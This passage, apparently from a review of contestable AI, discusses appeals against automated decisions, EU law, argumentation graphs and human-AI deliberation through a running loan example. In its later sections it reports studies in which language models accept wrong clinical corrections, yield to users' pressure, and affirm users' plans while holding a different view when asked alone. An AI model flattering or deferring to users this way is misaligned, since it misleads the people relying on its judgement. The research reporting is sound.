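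A person can also challenge a decision by showing that equally good models disagree about it. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a bank could have ended up with any of many different models that perform about equally well. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve him. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

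This disagreement is a good reason to review the case but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the 30% is not the probability that this refusal is a mistake. If the facts justify a refusal, the 30 models that approve him are wrong. Such disagreement seems to meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review more often than their standard for overturning a decision.

The remaining kind is evidence the system never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and the loan applicant might produce a contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses the additional facts optimally can expect to make no more wrong decisions than one who ignores them. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker has these facts about everyone. In an appeal, applicants submit what helps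 them and leave out the rest, so a bank that took every submission at face value could make worse decisions.

Since the scorecard cannot take the job contract into account, the applicant has to explain why it should change the result, and the bank has to judge whether he is right. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to negotiation. They admit that their scheme works best when both sides want accurate decisions, and they leave open who should mediate when they do not. They respond to the objection that this would be expensive by saying that an organisation that cannot support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

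### Arguments that a machine can weigh

Most systems could not take in the applicant's objection even if the bank wanted them to, because they accept only data, not arguments. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI meant to let systems handle arguments too. It represents a question as a graph of arguments that support or attack each other, and uses a formula to calculate how strong each argument is, given the others.

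The loan could give the following small graph, in which the numbers are invented and run from 0 to 1:

- The claim "refuse the loan" starts at 0.5.
- The argument "he missed two payments" supports the claim and starts at 0.6.
- The argument "those payments belong to someone else" attacks the missed payments and has a strength of 0.9.

In a common scheme known as DF-QuAD, support moves an argument part of the way towards 1, and an attack moves it part of the way towards 0:

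with support: start + (1 − start) × strength of support

with attack: start − start × strength of attack

Before the applicant objects, the claim has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. His objection cuts the strength of the argument about missed payments to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06. The claim then falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53.

The applicant has greatly weakened the only argument against him, but "refuse" still has a strength above 0.5. If the bank refuses whenever the claim exceeds 0.5, he still won't get the loan. Even a perfect objection, with a strength of 1, would only return the claim to its starting strength of 0.5. To bring it lower, he needs an argument in favour of the loan. Suppose his income attacks the claim with a strength of 0.3. When a claim has both support and attack, the formula uses the difference between them. Before his objection, the claim would have a strength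 of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.65, and after it, 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.06) = 0.38.

The starting value of a claim therefore works like a burden of proof, and someone at the bank has to set it. Someone also has to decide that the applicant's evidence deserves 0.9. If the system gave it 0.2, the claim would stay at 0.74 and the applicant would lose, even though he had told the truth. The graph does not settle such disagreements, but it shows where they are, so the applicant can object to the 0.2 specifically. He could not do that with a score from an opaque model.

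Leofante and colleagues argue that argumentation suits contestable AI better than other techniques do. They say a contestable system must be able to explain itself, exchange messages with the person who objects, and revise its decision when the objection succeeds. They add that the person needs a way to produce grounds for the objection. Explanations alone are not enough, because most explanation methods give one answer and allow no follow-up questions. Argumentation researchers have worked on each requirement separately, but Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining them into a complete system would take considerable engineering.

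Language models may make some of this easier. Leofante and colleagues cite work by Freedman and others on "argumentative" language models. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a starting strength, and a formula then computes the verdict. A person can dispute the verdict by adding an argument or changing a strength. They can inspect how the arguments lead to the verdict, but not how the model chose the strengths. A bank that kept its old scoring model and drew a graph to represent it would be in a worse position, because an applicant who successfully challenged the graph would again have refuted only an approximation of the model.

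### Professionals who contest their own tools

Professionals who use a system every day could challenge it from within, possibly before it harms anyone, whereas an applicant challenges it from outside after being refused. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) argue for giving professionals this ability in fields such as law and medicine. Their main example is predictive coding, software that lawyers use to search for relevant documents during litigation. They want such tools to let professionals examine the training data, inputs and decision rules, question the results as they work, and correct the system's reasoning. They also want professionals to choose thresholds for the situation at hand instead of accepting the software's defaults.

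Kluttz and colleagues take several design principles from Hirsch and others, who built a system that evaluates psychotherapists' sessions. The therapists both used the system and were judged by it, and managers might have used its ratings crudely against them. The designers therefore recommended releasing such a system in phases to expert users, letting them trace a rating back to what produced it, and letting them record their disagreement.

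A bank's reviewer with a similar tool could object to the 7-point deduction for a short credit history long before any applicant did, because she sees hundreds of files and may notice a pattern that no single applicant can. But she works for the bank, and her objection gives the applicant no right to an answer. For this reason, Lyons and colleagues distinguish a system that experts can question and correct from a procedure that lets the people affected appeal. They add that it may not be appropriate for the people affected to interact with the system at all.

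Kluttz and colleagues described contestable design as a research agenda without settled techniques. The existing tools they mention include Google's What-If Tool, which lets a user change data and compare how models respond. This helps a professional find grounds for an objection, but someone still has to receive the objection and act on it.

### Rights to contest and to an explanation

European law gives decision subjects several rights of this kind, and they differ in which decisions they cover.

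| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to express his view, and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision |
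| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Human intervention, an explanation, a chance to express his view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that use the output of a listed high-risk AI system and significantly affect a person in a way he considers adverse | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

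Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions of this kind. This right comes closest to letting someone object to the use of a machine at all. The article permits such decisions in certain circumstances, such as when a contract requires one or the person consents, and the right to contest is one of the safeguards that then apply. In the case of the invented loan, however, the bank's reviewer has to sign off the refusal, so the bank could argue that the decision is not "solely" automated and that the applicant has no right to contest it under Article 22. The decision subject can thus lose a legal protection because there is a human in the loop.

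How far that argument succeeds depends on what the reviewer does. The UK law refers to meaningful human involvement, so a person who approved everything without reading it should not count. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The problem should matter less in consumer credit because Article 18(8) of the new directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment that involves automated processing.

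The GDPR does not specify what contesting a decision involves. Lyons and colleagues report guidance suggesting that the organisation that made the decision must review it internally, but the guidance does not specify how. A court case has provided more detail on what the person must be told. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the credit assessor had reached its result, and the case went to the Court of Justice.

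On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see, a rule that would have helped the Houston teachers.

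The Court wanted explanations to enable people to challenge decisions, but its suggestion of telling them how different data would have changed the result would often fail to do so, for the reasons Freiesleben and colleagues give. The requirement to reveal which data the firm used looks more useful. The loan applicant would discover the missed payments and know at once that they were not his. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to try alternative inputs and to learn how uncertain a decision was, but the Court has not adopted that interpretation.

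Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation of a decision, but no right to have the decision reconsidered. It is separate from the Act's requirements for human overseers. A person who receives an explanation must look outside Article 86 for someone obliged to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out a related problem that no statute solves, which is that even an accurate account of what influenced a decision is useless to a person who cannot use it to contest, correct or object to anything.

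### Who appeals, and who is talked out of it

A right to appeal corrects only the mistakes that people appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation, which combines automated and human decisions. In the survey, 230 users had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. Their doubts may well have been justified, since users who did appeal complained of missing instructions, unanswered requests and a lack of human involvement. The 44% who appealed is not a reliable estimate for users in general, because respondents to a survey about moderation have probably had more trouble with it than most users.

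Success rates can also mislead, because they leave out wrong decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are wrong. Fifty people appeal, including 30 who were wrongly refused, and the bank reverses only those 30 decisions. Sixty per cent of appeals succeed and the reviewers make no mistakes, but 70 wrong refusals remain. A high success rate also doesn't show that most refusals are wrong, since people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. Judging the system would require checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody disputed.

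Explanations of AI-assisted decisions could change who appeals them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a ResponseSource press release, describes an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In it, 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants rated their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale.

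| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling respected, and the press release presents the results as good news for courts.

Fewer appeals are good news only if the people who stop appealing are those with weak grounds. An explanation could discourage weak appeals by showing people that the rulings against them were sound. But a general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an account of the recommendation itself. A general account contains little or nothing about a person's own case, so it can hardly have helped participants judge whether the ruling was right. It seems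 more likely that participants became less willing to appeal because they felt better treated.

Feeling respected has some value, and needless appeals waste both sides' time and money. But an explanation that discourages everyone equally will also discourage people like the loan applicant, who would have won. The participants were also only saying what they would do in an imaginary case, and people who had really lost something might be harder to placate. A better experiment would put a mistake in some of the rulings, such as a fact that the participant knows to be false, and mention it in the explanation. If explanations help people to contest decisions, the intention to appeal should rise for those rulings and fall for the others.

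## How can a person and a machine negotiate a decision?

People sometimes want a decision changed even though nobody has made a mistake. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) ran five workshops where 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US discussed machine decisions about credit, job applications, strokes and policing. Some participants wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker to look beyond the official criteria. An American gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree, leaving the family with medical bills that upset its other finances. A British participant wanted to offer an employer a month's trial in place of some missing qualifications. Participants believed a person could agree to such requests but a machine could not.

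Woodruff and colleagues call this quality negotiability, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. One participant described getting different answers from a credit card company at eleven o'clock and at one. This inconsistency helps customers who keep calling, but institutions automate decisions partly to prevent it.

In a negotiation, either side may change its position, whereas a clerk can grant a plea for leniency without any exchange of views. In the invented loan case, the reviewer thinks that 7 points is too much to deduct for a short credit history. If the bank's system answers her questions about the score of 46 but can never change it, the conversation is only an explanation. To negotiate with her, the system needs a way to determine how much to change the score in response to her argument, and this is the hardest part to design.

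### Bargaining over each factor

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system called Deliberative AI that uses a formula for this. Their test task was to predict whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme. The person and the system discuss the factors on which they differ, in four steps:

1. The person rates how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the chance of admission. Only then does she see the model's ratings, which are feature attributions.
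2. The screen shows both sets of ratings side by side, and the system points out the large differences.
3. The person types an argument or a question about a factor. A language model replies, using statistics from the prediction model and its training data, such as how the applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.
4. Either side can update. The person moves a slider, and the system recalculates its own rating.

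The language model handles the conversation, while a simple linear model makes the predictions. Ma and colleagues separated the two so that the language model would be less likely to invent its evidence. The system updates its rating of a factor, which they call its opinion, as follows:

new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI opinion + S × person's opinion] / [(1 − U) + S]

U is the model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The language model sets S by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including relevance, evidence and logic. The new opinion is a weighted average, and it shifts further when the model's uncertainty is higher or the argument scores higher.

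Suppose the reviewer argues that the short credit history should not lower the applicant's score at all. With an uncertainty of 0.3 and an argument strength of 0.7, the two opinions get equal weight, so the deduction falls from 7 points to 3.5. The score becomes 55 + 6 − 3.5 − 8 = 49.5, which is below the cut-off of 50, so the bank still refuses the loan. Her argument would have needed a strength of about 0.93 to reach the cut-off. The loan would depend on how strong a language model judged her argument to be, although the model cannot independently check what she knows about the applicant.

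The formula also rewards exaggeration. If the reviewer thinks a deduction of 3 points would be fair and says so, the system settles on 5 and the score is 48. To bring the deduction down to 3, she would have to claim that a short credit history deserves a bonus of 1 point. If the system let her apply the formula again with the same values, the deduction would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the applicant would get his loan without any new argument. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome has little reason to exploit the formula, but an applicant or a salesperson on commission would soon learn to do so.

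### Four admissions cases

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 153 people who had been admitted to a US graduate programme. Each judged four applicants. One group worked alone, another saw the model's recommendation with an ordinary feature attribution, and a third used Deliberative AI. Both AI groups made a first prediction before seeing the model's.

| | Ordinary explanation | Deliberative AI |
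|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in underreliance was not statistically significant. People using Deliberative AI also did not do significantly better than people working alone, who took a median of 23 seconds. The experiment therefore suggests that discussing a recommendation is better than reading an explanation of it, but it does not show that four minutes of discussion is better than working without AI.

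This early result comes from unusually difficult cases. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose applicants on whom the model was right half the time, compared with 80% on the full test set. As in the house-price test of Evaluative AI, this favoured a design that made people agree with the model less. People using Deliberative AI mostly stuck to their own judgement. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first forecast and 1 means adopting the model's, the median was 0.085 with Deliberative AI and 0.538 with ordinary explanations. A bank would need to know which files are hard before sending any for discussion. It could start with scores close to the cut-off, such as 46.

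The discussions made people warier of the model, but they also helped 15 of the 48 people using Deliberative AI notice its bias. The model added 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances for coming from the US and deducted 4 for coming from Asia. People could adjust that factor for the applicant they were assessing, but the model would make the same deduction for the next applicant from Asia.

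People liked being able to change the system's rating but were unsure what the change meant. Eleven thought the rating moved too much, and 13 did not understand why or how it moved. One could not tell whether the AI had updated "because of what I said or because it was programmed to", though both were true. Fifteen people also complained that the system relied on data at the expense of logic. In a pilot study, about a third of what people wrote rested on experience or personal belief and had nothing to do with the data. The system cannot look up a reply to such arguments, but the formula still lets them change the rating.

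### How calibrated forecasters reach agreement

A system could instead adjust its estimate toward the other side's as far as its experience with that side justifies. This idea goes back to a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose the reviewer thinks the applicant is 90% likely to repay and the model's estimate is 70%. Each estimate is a clue to the evidence behind it, so each side should adjust its own after learning the other's. Aumann showed that two perfect reasoners who began with the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, even if neither sees the other's evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But no bank employee is a perfect reasoner, and the reviewer and the model did not begin with the same beliefs.

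*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains a similar result from a much weaker assumption. In its protocol, a person and a model take turns stating a probability, each taking account of the other's last figure, until the two are close enough. Both then learn the outcome and go on to the next case. Each side's replies must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. If the model is conversation-calibrated, 70% of borrowers repaid in the cases where the reviewer said 90% and the model replied with 70%, and the same kind of match holds for every other pair of figures in every round.

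A little arithmetic shows why such an exchange improves accuracy. Among the borrowers just described, 70% repay and 30% do not, so the average squared error of each forecast is:

for 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

for 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The error falls by 0.04, which is the square of the gap between the forecasts. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous figure by d reduces the average squared error by d². This error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so large disagreements have to run out. Suppose that the two sides are still more than ε apart in at least a share δ of all cases. Each further round then reduces the average error by at least ε²δ, which gives a limit on the number of rounds:

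rounds ≤ 1/(ε²δ)

After that many rounds, the sides are within ε of each other in all but a share δ of cases. They can also exchange recommended actions, such as "lend" and "refuse", instead of probabilities. They then agree when each side estimates that the other's action is at most ε worse than its own. The limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, because every change of action gains at least ε rather than ε². With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limits are 1,000 rounds for probabilities and 100 for actions.

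Both are worst-case limits over a long series of cases, and real conversations could end much sooner. The guarantee is looser for a single conversation between two ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs. It allows up to 3,000 messages for probabilities and 151 for actions, and it can still fail one time in ten. In the admissions experiment, people typically stopped after two rounds.

### What each side knows, and what people may get wrong

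Negotiation can improve accuracy only if the person and the machine have different information. A doctor may notice how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to encode for a model, while the model has learned from far more patients than she will ever see. A bank's reviewer who has talked to the applicant has more to offer than one who has only the file that the scorecard has already processed. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which people answered questions on paediatric medicine, rated their confidence, and then discussed questions of their choice with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. Differences in knowledge and confidence between the person and the chatbot predicted the gains from discussion.

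Even when two sides agree, they may not have combined what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to this game. Two people each see one of two coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree, although between them they know the answer. The paper proves that this problem disappears if at least one side's own information beats a constant guess, even slightly, whenever their combined information does. The coins don't meet this condition because seeing only one of them doesn't improve the guess. Some facts about borrowers may also be useful only in combination. In that case, the reviewer would do better to give the system the fact itself than to keep exchanging percentages.

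The other assumptions are harder to meet. Collina and colleagues show how to turn any prediction model into one that stays approximately conversation-calibrated with any partner, but nobody can do the same to the reviewer. To learn how far to move, she would need to see many cases with each pair of figures and know how each case turned out, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

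Exaggeration causes less trouble when the model relies on the reviewer's track record than it does under Deliberative AI's formula. Suppose the reviewer says 95% whenever she really believes 80%, and 80% of those applicants do repay. A calibrated model bases its reply on what has happened after she said 95%, so it gradually learns to treat her 95% as 80%. A track record is therefore a better basis for changing an estimate than a score given to an argument, at least where outcomes become known.

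### When the machine gives way

Most systems that people can argue with today have neither safeguard. A general-purpose language model both forms the opinion and discusses it, and its training determines how easily it gives way. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily models give way in medicine, using 61 published cases and 21 variants of eight models. After a model had chosen a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The table shows how often some of the models switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and from the right one to a plausible wrong one.

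| Model | Accepted a right correction | Accepted a wrong correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning on | 12% | 7% |

An ideal partner would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o agreed with nearly everything, and Qwen3 with reasoning on agreed with very little. Lopez and colleagues describe these as styles of interaction that depend more on the model than on who is right.

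The figures also show how much a clinician can learn from a model's response when she challenges it. Suppose they disagree and each has a 50% chance of being right. If GPT-4o then switches to her answer, the chance that she is right rises to only 51%. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, it rises to about 80%. But she learns little if GPT-5 keeps its answer, because it also rejects most good corrections, and she still has about a 44% chance of being right.

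Giving reasons for a claim did not always make it more persuasive. Adding supporting reasons to a wrong diagnosis raised GPT-5's acceptance rate from 16.5% to 45.7% with reasoning off, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.9% to 42.9%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, but evaluate stated reasons more critically. They could not confirm this, and newer models may behave differently.

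A clinician can also influence a model before any argument begins. When the model saw a list of possible diagnoses from a clinician who had missed the right one, its own list included the right one 5.4 percentage points less often on average, even though it was instructed to do its own analysis. With an expert's list, it included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but partly because it could copy the answer. Similar copying appeared in data from a randomised trial of diagnostic workflows, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). After GPT-4o saw the clinician's list, the share of its own lists with at least three of the same diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

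Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use a compliant model get its list of diagnoses before sharing their own. Otherwise, a clinician may mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. Deliberative AI already makes the person commit to a view first, and the same precaution makes sense for the machine. In three models, simply adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning also recovered the diagnoses lost to bad input, while keeping the benefit of good input.

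### Facts, puzzles and matters of judgement

How readily a model gives in to a user also depends on the question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) collected 103,939 replies from conversations in which a user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer three times. When the question had a right answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. These are the results for eight models with reasoning switched off.

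| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up adopting it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer on an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes many clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Giving in on a personal choice is not necessarily an error, because such a choice has no correct answer. On the hard puzzles, the models gave way mostly on those they could not solve, adopting the user's answer in 35.5% of those conversations, compared with 3.5% when they could solve the puzzle. The user's tactics made little difference. Simply repeating the claim worked in 15.0% of conversations, and bad arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less often.

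In the loan case, a reviewer would probably find it hard to get a language model to change its answer about an entry it can read in the file. The model would be more likely to change its answer about whether a short credit history deserves a deduction of 7 points, because that is much harder to check in a conversation. Unfortunately, this is also the kind of question that calls for negotiation.

Longer arguments may also lead models to abandon correct facts. *SPINE* (2026) tracked models under sustained pressure and found that they accepted false factual premises more often than they complied with unethical requests. Developers train models to refuse unethical requests, but there is no comparable training for keeping to a correct fact when a user persists.

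More reasoning can make a model less likely to give in to a user who is wrong, but also less likely to accept a good correction. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models again at maximum reasoning, their rates of giving way on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. The user in these tests was never right, so a model that ignored everybody would have scored perfectly. The medical experiment included good corrections, and there reasoning made GPT-5 much less willing to accept those too. Someone choosing a model to negotiate with needs to know both how often it gives in when it should not and how often it accepts a good correction. Most tests of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, measure only the first.

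### When the person gives way

The opposite worry is that a fluent system will talk people out of sound judgements. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

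Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but talking to it had no clear effect on how much they gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged a plan outright.

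When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. This fails as negotiation because the participants never heard the position the model gave when asked on its own, so only one side's position was discussed. A bank reviewer leaning towards refusal might similarly hear from an agreeable assistant that refusal was sensible, and take this as independent support.

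A system can influence people without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked through dilemmas with language models instructed to support their reasoning without making recommendations. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. The donation experiment gives some reason to doubt that such shifts change what people do, but it covered only one decision and found only weak to moderate evidence that advice made no difference.

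A system that argues for a position can fail to improve people's judgment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific development. One group talked with a single AI system, which argued for an assigned statement that could be the false one and answered their questions. Their accuracy was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after it. Another group read a debate between two copies of the same system defending opposite statements, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

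A bank could have one AI system argue for refusing a loan and another argue for granting it. The reviewer would then hear the best case for lending even if she had not thought of it herself, and neither system could change sides to please her. Because their sides are fixed, the debate would not be a negotiation. Even if she proved that the applicant would repay, one system would still have to argue for refusal.

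## How can a person inform a machine decision?

Arguing with a system does little good if it lacks a fact. Suppose the applicant in the invented loan case has paid his rent on time for four years. The scorecard has no line for rent, so he still scores 46. If the bank added 5 points for a good rent record, he would score 51 and get the loan.

The rent record is a fact about one case. A person can also correct the reasons behind an output or supply a rule for future cases, and each of these requires the system to do something different.

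| What the person supplies | Loan example | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about this case | He has paid his rent on time for four years | Take the fact as an input, give it a weight and recalculate the score |
| A correction to the system's reasons | Applying on paper has nothing to do with repaying | Show what it relied on, accept the correction and retrain the model |
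| A rule for future cases | Count a good rent record for anyone with a short credit history | Store the rule, apply it wherever it fits and settle conflicts with other rules |

The hard part of adding a new fact is deciding how much weight to give it. The reviewer could type the rent record into a notes field today, but the score would stay at 46. To find out whether the record should count for 5 points, the bank needs rent records for many past borrowers and the outcomes of their loans. Until the bank has this data, the reviewer has to judge the record's value herself and override the score.

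A person's reason for one decision is easily mistaken for a general rule. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who picks one candidate for her PhD and many publications, and another for his industrial experience and large grants. Both reasons are sincere, but a system that turned the first into a general rule would reject the second candidate. The system needs information about which cases a person's statement is meant to cover.

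### What only the person knows

Some of the best evidence that people hold useful information comes from a technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. The fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 referrals.

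The workers often acted as if they had seen the right score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

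Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. For the highest-risk cases, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They sent 66% of all such cases for investigation, and still sent 57% of those that the tool had put in this group by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still showed a family's history correctly. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, and people hired later might not do as well. The study looked back at real decisions and could not vary these conditions, so it does not show which mattered most.

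The workers' knowledge improved their decisions but did not fix the tool's error. A worker who ignored a score of 4 because she saw three earlier referrals in the records may have protected a child, but the tool could make the same mistake about the next family. To inform the tool, she would have needed a way to report that one of its inputs was 0 and should have been 3.

### Correcting a model's reasons

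Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a way for corrections to reach the model itself. Explanatory interactive learning, as they call it, repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a case whose answer it does not know, usually one from which the model could learn a lot.
2. It predicts the answer and shows which inputs mattered most to the prediction.
3. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but rests on something irrelevant, she marks the irrelevant input.
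4. The system makes copies of the case with the same answer, but changes the marked input in each copy.
5. It adds the case and the copies to the training data, retrains the model and picks another case.

Ordinary feedback on answers can't catch a model that is right for the wrong reason, because there is no wrong answer to correct. Suppose a bank trains a tiny model on two past borrowers. One had missed payments, applied on a paper form and defaulted. The other had missed none, applied online and repaid. Nothing in these records shows which difference matters, so a training method that prefers small weights would divide the weight equally:

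estimate = ½ × missed payments + ½ × paper form

Each input counts as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and an estimate above 0 predicts a default. The model classifies both borrowers correctly, with estimates of +1 and −1. But for a new applicant who has missed no payments and applies on paper, the estimate is −½ + ½ = 0, which predicts neither default nor repayment.

The reviewer marks the paper form as irrelevant in the explanation for the first borrower. The system adds a copy of that borrower who applied online and also defaulted. The only weights that fit all three examples exactly are 1 for missed payments and 0 for the paper form. The new applicant's estimate is now −1, and the model predicts that he will repay.

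Teso and Kersting tried the method on a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a patch of random shade raised the test result to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%.

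In this early result, a program stood in for the person and marked the patch correctly every time, so the result shows what perfect corrections can do. Even then, the effect depended on the type of model. In another task, the corrections had little effect on a model poorly suited to rules based on only a few inputs, but they had a clear effect on a similar model designed for such rules.

The method also relies on the person's judgement about a case that nobody has observed, because the borrower who missed payments, applied online and defaulted is invented. If people who apply on paper do default more often, perhaps because the bank checks paper forms less carefully, the correction removes a useful signal.

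### How good are people's corrections?

Researchers have more recently examined what happens when the corrections or the explanations are imperfect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly marked the face an image classifier had found, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

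When the box was wrong, participants' final placement covered 69% of the face on average. When it was exactly right, they could have scored 100% by pressing "confirm", but they averaged 80% in the first experiment and 84% in the second. People therefore made some correct explanations worse, as well as repairing wrong ones. In the first experiment, coverage averaged 88% on easy pictures and 62% on hard ones. Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether seeing many errors early or late would distort people's feedback, and they found only small effects.

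Nearly everyone can find a face, so corrections to a credit model could well be worse, though a reviewer would normally have more than six seconds. The experiments also can't show how much the mistakes would have harmed a model, because the classifier was fictitious and nothing was retrained.

People may also correct a model because they have misread its explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that when people want to know something an explanation does not cover, they make up assumptions about how it works and reason from them. For example, a reviewer who sees −7 for a short credit history might assume each extra year would restore a fixed number of points, and then try to correct a weight the model does not have. In a study with 316 participants, a conversational guide that clarified the explanation and offered additional ones made people significantly better at recognising what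 the original did not cover.

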